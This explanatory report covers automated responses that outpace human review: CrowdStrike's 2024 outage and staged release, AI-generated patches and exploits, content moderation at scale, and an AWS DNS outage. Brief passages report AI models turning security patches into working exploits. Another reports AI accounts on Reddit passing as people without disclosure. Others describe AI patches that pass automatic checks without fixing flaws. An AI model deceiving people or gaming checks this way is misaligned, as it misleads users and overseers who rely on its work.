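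Automatic isolation pays off only if acting at once against the real attack saves more money than 120 mistaken isolations cost. Isolating a laptop for half an hour might cost $25 in lost work, so the saving has to exceed $3,000. Stopping an attack that locks a company's files would easily save that much. If half an hour without a central server costs $20,000, the saving has to exceed $2.4 million, so it is probably better to ask a person first.

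The calculation assumes that false alarms come one at a time. A bad detection rule could isolate all 10,000 machines in the same minute, including those of the people who would have to release them.

### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early during start-up so that it is running before malicious programs start. This lets the sensor monitor the machine closely, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

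CrowdStrike sent out two kinds of update. New sensor code went first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Data files called Rapid Response Content listed new patterns for the existing code to look for. These files skipped the staged rollout because they were meant to keep up with attackers.

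CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a new type of pattern that the company introduced in February 2024. The pattern's definition had 21 fields, but the sensor code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. This did no harm while the 21st field accepted any value, because the sensor then did not need to read the missing one.

Several checks could have caught the mismatch:

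- The automated tests used 12 cases, all of which accepted anything in the 21st field.
- A stress test also used a pattern that matched any value.
- The first four releases, in March and April, worked because they too left the 21st field open.
- A program called the Content Validator checked each new file against the definition, which said 21, and not against the code, which supplied 20.
- The code itself did not check whether a value existed before trying to read it.

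At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file that had passed its Content Validator. The file set a specific condition on the 21st field, so sensors tried to read a 21st value, which was past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). In the 78 minutes the file was live, it crashed over 8.5 million machines, or about 109,000 a minute on average. The 8.5 million figure comes from Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024).

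The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the file, but did little for the others. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes many as stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting, and a computer in that state can't reliably download a correction. Customers and CrowdStrike's staff began repairing machines by hand, and some were back within hours. The company introduced automated repair methods only on 22 July, three days later. If each repair took 15 minutes, fixing all 8.5 million machines by hand would have taken about 2.1 million hours of work.

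CrowdStrike reported that the number of its Windows sensors online was over 97 per cent of the pre-update level on 24 July and about 99 per cent on 29 July. These figures include machines that never crashed. If half of all sensors had crashed and 3 per cent of the total were still offline, 6 per cent of the crashed machines would not have recovered.

The time to a stop in the loss formula was 78 minutes, but the damage continued for days. Knight Capital's staff also took most of an hour to stop a fault. Knight could sell its unwanted shares in bulk, whereas people had to work on many of the crashed computers one by one.

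### What staged release would have changed

CrowdStrike already released its code in stages. It concluded in its analysis that it should release each new data file the same way, and it has since added stages in which it monitors data from the machines before continuing the release. Customers can now also choose when and where they receive the files.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty update to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million machines, it would have exposed 85,000 of them. If it had noticed the crashes during a one-hour wait before sending the update to the rest, the other 8.4 million would have kept running. At 15 minutes per machine, repairs would then have taken about 21,000 hours instead of 2.1 million.

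But the company needed 78 minutes to withdraw the update. If the release had continued automatically after an hour, all other machines would have been exposed for 18 minutes, and about 1.9 million of them would have crashed at the average rate of the real event. Staff might have taken even longer to withdraw the update, since 85,000 crashes attract less attention than millions.

| Release plan | Machines that crash |
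|---|---|
| No stages, withdrawal after 78 minutes | 8.5 million |
| 1% first, everyone else after an hour regardless, withdrawal after 78 minutes | About 2 million |
| 1% first, everyone else only after a successful check | At most 85,000 |
| 1% first, automatic stop once 1% of that group falls silent | About 8,000 |

The last row assumes that the first group receives the update evenly over the hour and that each machine normally reports every five minutes. The limit is 850 silent machines, and about 7,000 more receive the update before their silence can be detected. Waiting therefore helps much more if a program checks the result and can stop the release.

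Staging works less well for faults that are rare or slow to appear. If a fault crashes one machine in 100,000, there is a 43 per cent chance that no machine in a first group of 85,000 will crash. That is tolerable, because the full release would then crash only about 85 machines. Delayed faults are a more serious problem. The mismatch in CrowdStrike's code went unnoticed for five months. Waiting an hour in February would not have revealed it, but staging the July file that triggered it would have.

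### The case against waiting

While the first group tests an update, everyone else goes without its protection. CrowdStrike defends Rapid Response Content by arguing that defenders have to identify and respond to threats as quickly as attackers now act. If attackers start using a flaw 35 minutes into a one-hour wait, the 99 per cent of customers still without the update are exposed for the remaining 25 minutes.

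Whether staged release is worth the delay depends on how common attacks and faulty updates are. Suppose a new rule would block an attack that infects one machine in a million each hour. Delaying the rule by an hour on 8.4 million machines then allows about eight infections. If one update in 10,000 is as bad as the one in July 2024, staging prevents an average of 840 crashes per update. Immediate release is better only if an infection does more than 100 times as much harm as a crash. That is possible, because one infected machine can give an attacker access to a whole network.

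The 19 July update, however, was sent by CrowdStrike to collect data on possible new attack methods, so an hour's delay would have done very little harm. A company could base the wait on the update's urgency, perhaps a day for routine changes and ten minutes for a rule against an attack in progress. Even a ten-minute wait would have revealed that the first machines were crashing.

Staging a patch for a flaw carries an additional risk, because attackers can study the patch as soon as the first group receives it.

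### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

In 2026 AI made it easier to turn security patches into attacks. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Criminals have had the same idea, and Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports that Google discovered an AI system built for this purpose.

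Attackers with fast programs can read a newly released patch before organisations with slow approval processes install it. Patching faster shortens the time that systems are exposed but leaves less time for tests.

Even keeping a flaw secret until its patch is ready may no longer work. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays the account of a programmer whose agents found a flaw before its patch was public, working from a rough idea of what it concerned. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that a rumour about a flaw can sometimes be enough for agents to find it.

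In October 2026, researchers using OpenAI's technology helped find two severe flaws in PHP, a web programming language. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, reports that details leaked before a planned coordinated announcement. PHP's developers released an emergency patch on 21 October. Nearly 70 per cent of websites needed the patch, according to *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026). *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) describes how governments and companies around the world took sites offline that day.

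The attacks came later than the warnings suggested. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, reported that two security companies announced successful break-ins and then retracted the claims. On the evening of 26 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave civilian federal agencies until that Thursday to install the patch. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, reported the first confirmed successes on 27 October, six days after the patch came out. Most website owners could probably have spent a day testing the patch on a few servers first, but they couldn't have known that on 21 October, when it was released. An owner who took the median 87 days to patch would not finish until mid-January 2027.

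Some of them had help from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. At 3:02 a.m. UTC on 21 October, it began to block requests that tried to exploit the flaws. This protected customers' sites without changing their servers and gave the owners time to test the patch. If the filter had blocked legitimate visitors, Cloudflare could have removed it centrally instead of repairing each server. But a faulty filter on so much traffic can disrupt many sites at once, so it needs a staged release too.

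### The outages of November 2026

A few weeks later, a series of outages raised the suspicion that hurried patching was breaking things. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, give these causes:

| Date | Organisation | Cause, as far as known |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | In part, a hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun installing over the summer |
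| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network, which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected the bank's hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | Routine maintenance, according to the agency |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that these outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. Only the NSA's outage has a reported connection to the patching rush. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back online after work that followed the PHP alert.

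The outages are therefore weak evidence that AI-driven patching is making computer systems less reliable. Large organisations have outages in most months, and several in one week attract more attention than the same number spread over a year. Grantham-Philips and colleagues, however, report that work on the PHP flaws caused limited outages and delays, as one would expect when many organisations change important software in a hurry.

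Staged release can also miss defects that take months to appear. Microsoft's defect stayed hidden until a server upgrade exposed it months after installation began, and few companies would wait that long before sending a security fix to everyone.

### Can machines write the patches?

If people can't write patches fast enough, programs might do it instead. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the 2025 final, systems built by seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours, looking for flaws planted in real open-source software and trying to fix them.

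DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, which is 68 per cent of those planted and 80 per cent of those found. Patches took an average of 45 minutes, and each successful task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for them. All 11 patches were for Java software and none for C, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

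Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later examined how reliable such patches are. They gave two simpler AI agents the planted flaws and inputs that crashed the faulty programs. Automatic checks then tested whether each patched program could be built, no longer crashed on that input and still passed its functional tests. Two people independently reviewed the 110 patches that passed. They rejected 20 of the 53 from one agent (38 per cent) and 26 of the 57 from the other (46 per cent).

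Some of these patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. Others blocked one route to the flaw but left another open, and some changed what the program did. One made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak. An organisation that installed such patches automatically might wrongly believe it was safe, or might break software that had worked.

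Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Newer models probably do better, but they are also better at attacking, as the Firefox test shows. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted by the Associated Press in November 2026, still considered AI worse at writing patches than at exploiting flaws.

The finalists' own patches varied even more, with the share of correct patches ranging from 23 to 100 per cent across the five teams for which Zhang and colleagues give figures. The more accurate systems tended to test a patch against several inputs that caused crashes, keep searching for crashes afterwards, or have a model criticise the result. The scoring did little to discourage guessing, since a team that got half of its submissions wrong lost only about 6 per cent of its points, a much lighter penalty than a hospital would want.

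The systems themselves also had reliability problems. The second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through the final, and the winner built most of its lead by staying in operation. A company that depends on automated repair needs a plan for when the repair system is down.

Human review adds its own delay. Checking the 110 patches took two person-weeks, or about 44 minutes each, so one reviewer can check about 11 a day. The AI cost only about $3 per patch. Better automatic checks would help more than faster patch writing because they would leave fewer bad patches for people to find.

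### What to automate

The safest responses to automate affect few machines and are easy to undo, such as isolating one laptop. Intruders take an average of 29 minutes to spread, so waiting for approval may work in the daytime, but an analyst who has to be woken up may respond too late. Kutscher recommends treating even routine malware alerts as urgent. This makes sense for laptops, but the advice comes from a company that sells such services. Each organisation has to measure its own false-alarm rate before applying the advice to more important systems.

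| Response | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one ordinary computer or suspend one employee's account | A program | Little is lost in a false alarm, and staff can reverse it within minutes |
| Filter out requests aimed at one known flaw | A program, after a short trial on part of the traffic | It leaves the servers unchanged, and one command removes it |
| Install a software maker's patch on ordinary computers | A program, in stages with an automatic stop | Some patches fail, but the first group limits the damage |
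| Install a patch written by AI | A person | Reviewers rejected 38 to 46 per cent of patches that had passed automatic checks |
| Disconnect a central server or take a public website offline | A person | A false alarm stops work for everyone who depends on it |

Limiting in advance how many machines a program may isolate can contain the damage from a bad detection rule. If the program may isolate at most 50 of the company's 10,000 machines in an hour, a bad rule costs about $1,250 in lost work before a person must approve more. Without the limit, it could cost $250,000. A real attack might also reach more than 50 machines, so the program should alert someone well before it reaches the limit. That person then has to decide whether the network is under attack or the detection rule is wrong, which the program may be unable to tell apart.

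## Content moderation when posts and removals outrun human review

On online platforms, posts spread faster than people can review them, and programs remove posts faster than people can hear appeals. Leaving a harmful post up for a week does damage because people copy it faster than reviewers can find the copies. If a platform wrongly removes a post about tonight's protest and restores it next week, hardly anyone will still want to read it. That makes the mistake harder to fix than a security program's wrongful isolation of a laptop, which staff can reverse within minutes.

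### A live video and 1.5 million copies

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. One of the company's vice-presidents gave its account in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Start | The broadcast began and drew fewer than 200 views while it was live |
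| 17 minutes | The broadcast ended, and no viewer had reported it |
| 29 minutes | The first report from a user reached Facebook |
| Time not given | Police contacted Facebook, which removed the video within minutes, after about 4,000 views in all |
| First 24 hours | Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies during upload and removed about 300,000 others after they had appeared |

The live video of the attack lasted 17 minutes, long enough for a person to stop it, but nobody at Facebook knew about it. The company's software did not recognise the footage because it had been trained on too few similar examples. A more sensitive detector might have flagged thousands of video-game streams, and reviewers could have missed the real attack among them. The first report came after the broadcast had ended, when Facebook gave priority only to reports about suicide.

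Some people suggested a delay like the one television stations use. Rosen rejected this because Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day. A television delay works because a producer watches the channel, and Facebook had nobody to watch each stream. Rosen also argued that a delay would hold up viewers' reports, but in this case there were no reports to delay.

Before anyone reported the video to Facebook, a user of the 8chan message board had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site, so removing the original could no longer stop the spread. In the next 24 hours, people tried to upload more than 1,000 copies a minute to Facebook. If checking each copy took one minute, checking them all would have required a full shift from about 3,100 reviewers, a fifth of the 15,000 that Facebook had.

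Software did most of the moderation by comparing digital fingerprints. A typical method shrinks an image to a small grey grid and records the pattern of light and dark as, say, 64 ones and zeros. Two images count as a match if only a few digits differ. Saving a picture in another format might change three digits, while filming it off a television at an angle might change 25. A platform that accepts up to ten differences would catch the reformatted copy but miss the filmed one. Raising the limit to 25 would catch both, but it would also block about one unrelated picture in 20, assuming that their digits agree only by chance.

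Facebook found over 800 visually distinct versions of the Christchurch video. Some users had edited it to evade Facebook's matching system. Others had filmed a television or recorded their screen, and many copies showed a browser toolbar. The system could block a very different version only after somebody had found a copy of that version and added its fingerprint. Facebook also began to compare soundtracks, which often stayed the same when the picture changed.

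### One hour from the order

In the European Union, a national authority can order a service to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving the order, according to FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights. The rule has applied since June 2022. An official quoted by EUbusiness promised that attacks like the one in Christchurch could no longer "be used to pollute screens and minds".

The rule would have made little difference to the original Christchurch video. The hour starts when the order arrives, and Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police. The deadline doesn't cover the time before the police made contact, when nobody who could act knew about the video. An order to remove one copy also doesn't help find the other 300,000.

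Critics worry most about mistakes. A small website may have nobody on duty at night who can judge whether a removal order is lawful, so it will obey. FRA found that moderation by authorities and platforms can fall disproportionately on Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny.

France's Loi Avia of 2020 had already tried to make platforms remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours, without an order from a public authority. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the Constitutional Council struck the law down. The Council reasoned that illegality is often not obvious and that platforms had no time to wait for a judge. The EU rule addresses part of this objection, because a public authority makes the decision and the platform only carries it out.

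Authorities have issued few removal orders. By the end of 2023 the European Commission knew of at least 349, from six member states, or about 18 a month. Agence Europe's *Removal of terrorist content online, Member States have issued 349 removal orders* notes an increase after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, particularly in Germany. So few orders support neither the hope that the rule would keep terrorist content off the internet nor the fear of mass censorship.

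### How much a late removal prevents

Truong and colleagues estimated how long illegal content stayed online in 2024, using records that platforms must file under the EU's Digital Services Act. The average time from posting to removal was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. Copyright accounted for 92 per cent of the YouTube cases, so the YouTube average is a poor guide to how long violent material stayed up. YouTube's average for hate speech was 12 days.

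They then simulated how posts spread among 10,000 accounts and varied the average time to removal:

- Under nine hours, removal prevented about 95 per cent or more of the spread.
- At one day, it prevented only about 60 per cent of the views.
- Beyond 46 days, it had almost no effect on how much illegal content was in circulation.

Platforms report that they usually act within 24 hours of a notice. Most of the delay therefore probably comes before anyone reports the post, as it did in Christchurch. A shorter deadline for acting on notices would not reduce that earlier delay.

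The simulation assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones, but observations of Facebook are consistent with its results. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) estimates that removed posts had already received over three quarters of the engagement (likes, comments and shares) they would ever have received. Only 61 of the 3,843 removed posts had gone viral, yet their removal accounted for over two fifths of the engagement prevented. These posts also stayed up longer than the others. Checking the fastest-spreading posts first would therefore prevent much more harm with the same number of reviewers.

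### YouTube without its reviewers

In spring 2020 the coronavirus pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers at home. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company chose to let software remove more videos and accept more mistakes, rather than remove only what its remaining staff had time to check.

Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives the total number of videos removed. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* report what happened to the appeals.

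| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | Less than half as many | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | About 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

YouTube received 159,000 more appeals than in the previous quarter and reinstated 120,000 more videos. If the usual appeals kept arriving and succeeding at the same rates as before, about three quarters of the additional ones succeeded. The software's extra removals were evidently much less accurate than earlier removals, at least among videos whose owners appealed.

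Fewer than 3 per cent of removals led to an appeal, so nobody knows how many of the others were wrong. The 161,000 reinstated videos are 1.4 per cent of all those removed. If half of all removals had been mistaken, 5.7 million videos would have been wrongly removed. The actual number is probably well below that, because people who know they have broken the rules seldom appeal, though many owners of harmless videos don't appeal either.

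YouTube reduced the harm from its mistakes by putting more staff on appeals and by generally not issuing strikes, which can lead to the loss of a channel, for removals that no person had reviewed. The second measure is a good model for automatic enforcement because it keeps the heavier penalty for cases that someone has looked at.

### Fifty million reversals

Since the pandemic ended, platforms have continued to move review from people to software. In August 2025 TikTok put hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain at risk as it shifted more of the work to AI. In June 2025, after complaints about mass suspensions, Meta acknowledged a technical error that affected some Facebook groups.

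The Digital Services Act gives users in the EU the right to contest such decisions, including account suspensions and reduced visibility. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions with the platforms themselves in the Act's first two years, and that the platforms overturned about 30 per cent of them. That averages about 226,000 challenges and 68,000 reversals a day. Users mostly contest decisions they think are mistaken, so the 30 per cent figure isn't the error rate for all moderation decisions.

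Users can also go to independent bodies outside the courts, which reviewed more than 1,800 cases, about one for every 90,000 decisions that users contested with the platforms. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) reports that the centre overturned more than three quarters of the decisions in its first period, up to August 2025. Only persistent users get that far, and they probably have better cases than most.

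Wrongful account suspensions are the hardest moderation errors to correct. Appeals Centre Europe says that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, the platform is unable or unwilling to supply the content that led to the suspension, so the centre cannot judge for itself whether the suspension was justified. For the same reason, nobody has a reliable count of wrongful suspensions.

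Reversing a wrongful removal may come too late to matter. If a post would have received 80 per cent of its readers on the first day, restoring it on the third day recovers at most a fifth of them. If a shop's account is removed in the week before Christmas, restoring it in January doesn't bring back the customers the shop lost.

### More music than anyone can hear

Generated content can outrun human review even when no single item is harmful. The music streaming service Deezer says it now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). On peak days they make up more than half of all new tracks. In September 2025 the number was 30,000 a day (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

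At three minutes each, 90,000 tracks last 4,500 hours, so it would take more than 560 people, each listening for eight hours a day, to hear every track once. They would also be poor at recognising AI music. In a survey for Deezer, 97 per cent of people could not tell two AI songs from a human one.

Few people listen to these AI-generated tracks, which account for 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent. A fraudster can upload 10,000 generated tracks and use programs to play each one 100 times, which produces a million streams without making any track popular enough to attract attention. Streaming services typically divide a pot of money according to streams, so fake streams take income from other musicians. Deezer doesn't pay for streams it detects as fraudulent.

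Deezer uses software to label AI tracks and keep them out of its recommendations, but does not delete them. It plans to let users hide them from search results too before the end of 2026. Keeping the tracks available is sensible because the detector makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the roughly 90,000 non-AI tracks that arrive each day, about 90 of them would lose recommendations, but listeners could still play them. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Deezer's researchers acknowledged the detector recognised only the output of certain tools, so people could get around it. Deezer also sells this technology to others, which gives it a reason to stress the size of the problem.

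Much less is known about AI accounts that work together on social networks. In April 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich disclosed that their AI accounts had argued with members of a Reddit debating forum for months without telling them they were talking to AI. This shows that such accounts can pass as people, but not how many others do so. The simplest test for automation, checking whether an account posts too fast, would also miss such accounts if they posted at a human pace.

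### What a limit on forwarding does

Reviewers can't read WhatsApp messages to check them, because encryption lets only the sender and recipients read them. In India, rumours about child kidnappers spread on the service and led to lynchings (Fortune, 2019). To slow the spread of messages, WhatsApp responded by limiting how many chats a user can forward a message to at once.

In July 2018 WhatsApp limited forwarding to 20 chats and tested a limit of five in India. It applied the lower limit worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020 it limited messages that people had already forwarded many times to one chat at a time.

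A simple calculation shows what such caps do to a cascade, in which readers pass a message on to new readers, who pass it on again:

new readers per reader = share of readers who forward × chats each forwards to × new readers per chat

This example assumes that each chat brings four new readers, since some chats are groups, and that everyone who forwards uses the full allowance. If 2 per cent of readers forward a message to 20 chats each, each reader leads to an average of 0.02 × 20 × 4 = 1.6 new readers, so each round of forwarding is larger than the last. With a cap of five chats, the average falls to 0.4 and the message dies out. The table starts with 100 readers.

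| Cap | Ordinary rumour (2% forward it) | Very viral rumour (10% forward it) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 chats | Passes a million readers after 18 rounds | Passes a million readers after 5 rounds |
| 5 chats | Dies out after about 167 readers | Passes a million readers after 13 rounds |
| 1 chat | Dies out after about 109 readers | Dies out after about 167 readers |

A cap of five stops the ordinary rumour but only slows the very viral one, which still helps. If a round takes two hours and a newspaper needs 12 hours to check the viral rumour, about 12,700 people will have read it by then under the cap of five. Under the cap of 20, the formula gives 30 million, although in practice the rumour would start to run out of new readers before reaching that number. In the delay model, the cap lowers the growth rate *a* but doesn't change the fact-checker's delay τ.

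*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) found much the same in a more realistic simulation. De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues reconstructed networks of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and compared forwarding caps of 256, 20 and five. The lower caps slowed the spread by a factor of ten or more, but highly viral content still reached the whole network. The groups in their data are unusually well connected, so messages among families and friends probably spread less easily.

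WhatsApp reported that the five-chat cap reduced forwarding by 25 per cent (The Jakarta Post, 2020). The number of highly forwarded messages fell by 70 per cent after the one-chat cap, according to The Star's *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70%* (2020). Outsiders can't check either figure. Users can also get around the caps by copying the text and pasting it into as many chats as they like, according to Gadgets 360.

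A small share of such users can undo the cap. If one in ten people who forward the very viral rumour pastes it into 20 chats and the rest obey the one-chat cap, forwarders send it to an average of 2.9 chats each. Each reader then brings in 1.16 new readers, and the rumour grows again. A program can paste much faster than a person, so the cap also needs limits on how many messages one account can send and how easily someone can open new accounts.

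### Pausing a post until someone has checked it

Platforms that can read posts could also stop promoting a fast-spreading post until a person has reviewed it, an idea modelled on stock market circuit breakers.

*Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) simulated a strict rule under which a post could not gain engagement past a set number without a moderator's approval. A threshold of 100 engagements led to a lasting reduction in engagement with anti-vaccine content, but thresholds of 500 and 1,000 did not. The study concluded that a threshold of 100 would probably create too much work for moderators to be practical.

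The work grows quickly as the threshold falls. Suppose 100,000 posts a day pass 100 engagements and a moderator can check 400 a day. The platform needs 250 moderators on an ordinary day. If a disputed election doubles the number of such posts, those 250 would fall behind by 100,000 posts a day, just when a pause matters most. The Christchurch broadcast, with fewer than 200 views, might never have reached even 100 engagements.

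A milder form of moderation doesn't depend on reviewers. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues fitted a model to 10.5 million Twitter posts about false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022). They compared removing everything on a story with making it slightly less contagious, for instance by no longer recommending it.

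| Measure in the model | Reduction in posts about the story |
|---|---|
| Remove everything after 30 minutes | 94% |
| Remove everything after 4 hours | 56% |
| Make the story 10% less contagious after 4 hours | 45% |

After four hours, a 10 per cent reduction in contagion works almost as well as complete removal, because the effect compounds each time somebody shares the story. It is also far easier to justify while nobody is sure whether the story is false. But a platform has to recognise the story in time, and all three measures achieve much less if it catches only one story in five. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore also tested modest versions of several measures together. Slowing only 5 per cent of content, combined with prompts that made people share 10 per cent less, bans on repeat offenders and a few removals, cut the total by 53 per cent.

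These are simulations, and in practice people may respond to a slowdown by posting screenshots. Markets reopen after a halt with an auction, but paused posts have no equivalent. Readers don't wait for a paused post, and they may have lost interest by the time a moderator approves it.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) suggests a filter that needs no moderator. The recommendation program would not promote a post until it predicted enough thoughtful responses, so quick reactions such as likes could no longer spread the post on their own. In simulations of X, formerly Twitter, this moved attention away from unreliable content without reducing overall engagement. The result depends on how well a program can predict thoughtful responses, and people who run many AI accounts could learn to post responses that it counts as thoughtful.

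### Notes from volunteers and from AI

X leaves most posts up and lets volunteers attach corrections, called Community Notes. A note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, and in practice this takes at least ten ratings.

A post has often done most of its spreading before a community note appears on it. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) measured the longest chain of reposts from one person to the next. After a note appeared, this chain grew 40 per cent less than it would have otherwise. Its total length was only 4.5 per cent shorter, because nearly all of the growth had come before the note.

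Since September 2025, AI programs have also been allowed to propose notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one for three months and compared its notes with human ones on the same posts. Raters on the left, centre and right all judged the AI notes more favourably on average, but only 13 per cent of those notes became visible, compared with 18 per cent of the human notes.

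The AI notes mostly came later than the human ones because X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, whereas people could write a note as soon as they saw a post. Where a post had both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. The AI notes therefore had less time to collect ratings and received a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes.

By June 2026 this had changed for at least one program. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own AI writer, which proposed the first lasting note on 60 per cent of the posts where it competed with other writers. It works through a much larger stream of posts, including some that only a few users have questioned. Half the posts in this stream are still more than three hours old when they enter it. In the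 smallest stream, which contains the posts with the most requests for a note, the median age on entry is ten hours. The main delay is still the time people take to notice that something is wrong.

Faster writing also leaves fewer ratings for each note. More than half of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, so many were never properly evaluated. To protect its volunteers, X limits how many notes an AI writer can write each day based on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500. The company's program also checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are rated poorly. It wrote 52 per cent of the notes that became visible but used only 22 per cent of all ratings.

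The number of notes rated helpful each day has grown by 86 per cent since AI writers joined. Miller and colleagues were evaluating their own product, and a note rated helpful may still be false. But the arrangement is a promising way to handle a shortage of human review, because AI writers get more human attention only if people find their notes helpful. It would work less well if AI accounts also rated notes.

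### Is it censorship to slow a post down?

All of these limits also slow lawful messages. A cap that holds back a rumour about kidnappers also holds back a flood warning, and a pause on fast-spreading posts would delay eyewitness video of police violence, whose value depends on reaching people that day. Opponents can fairly say that delaying news is a way of suppressing it, and that a company or government could use these limits against its critics.

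Defenders reply that a forwarding cap applies to every message regardless of the opinion it expresses, and leaves people free to write what they want. They also argue that a right to speak does not include a right to have a recommendation program promote that speech to millions of strangers. This argument is weaker when a few platforms carry most public debate, since a post that no program recommends may find hardly any readers.

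The objection is strongest when somebody chooses which posts to slow. Truong and colleagues recommend immediate removal only for obvious cases, and suggest reducing the visibility of doubtful posts until a reviewer has decided. This is less drastic than deletion but harder to notice, because users whose posts are slowed may think that nobody was interested. Users in the EU have a right to contest reduced visibility, but it is of little use unless the platform tells them that their post was slowed.

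A time limit on the pause would also help. If a platform had to resume normal promotion after one hour unless a reviewer objected, a backlog could not hold back posts for days. People trying to spread a false story could flood the reviewers with other posts until the hour was up, so the platform would also need to limit how many posts one group of accounts could add to the queue.

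## AI agents in shared software systems and the limits of human approval

Late on 19 October 2025, two copies of the same program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing company, ran at such different speeds that they cut off a database service many other companies depend on. The program was ordinary automation without a language model, but AI agents now work in similar systems, where several programs change the same records and people see the result afterwards.

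AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the program that kept the database's DNS records up to date. DNS is the directory in which computers look up one another's addresses. A planning program regularly drew up a new list of addresses, and three copies of a second program, called Enactors, put the latest plan into the directory. The copies worked independently so that the service would survive if one of them failed. This is what went wrong:

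1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in place and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached the database's main address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and by now that check was out of date.
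4. The second Enactor then deleted all plans much older than its own, including the one that the slow Enactor had just put in place.

The directory now had no address for the database, and none of the Enactors could repair it.

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The addresses disappeared |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identified the directory as the cause |
| 2:25 a.m. | They finished restoring the addresses |
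| 4:14 a.m. | They restricted incoming work and began restarting the program that manages AWS's servers, which could not catch up |
| 9:36 a.m. | They switched off an automatic safeguard that was taking healthy capacity out of service |
| 2:20 p.m. | The disruption ended |

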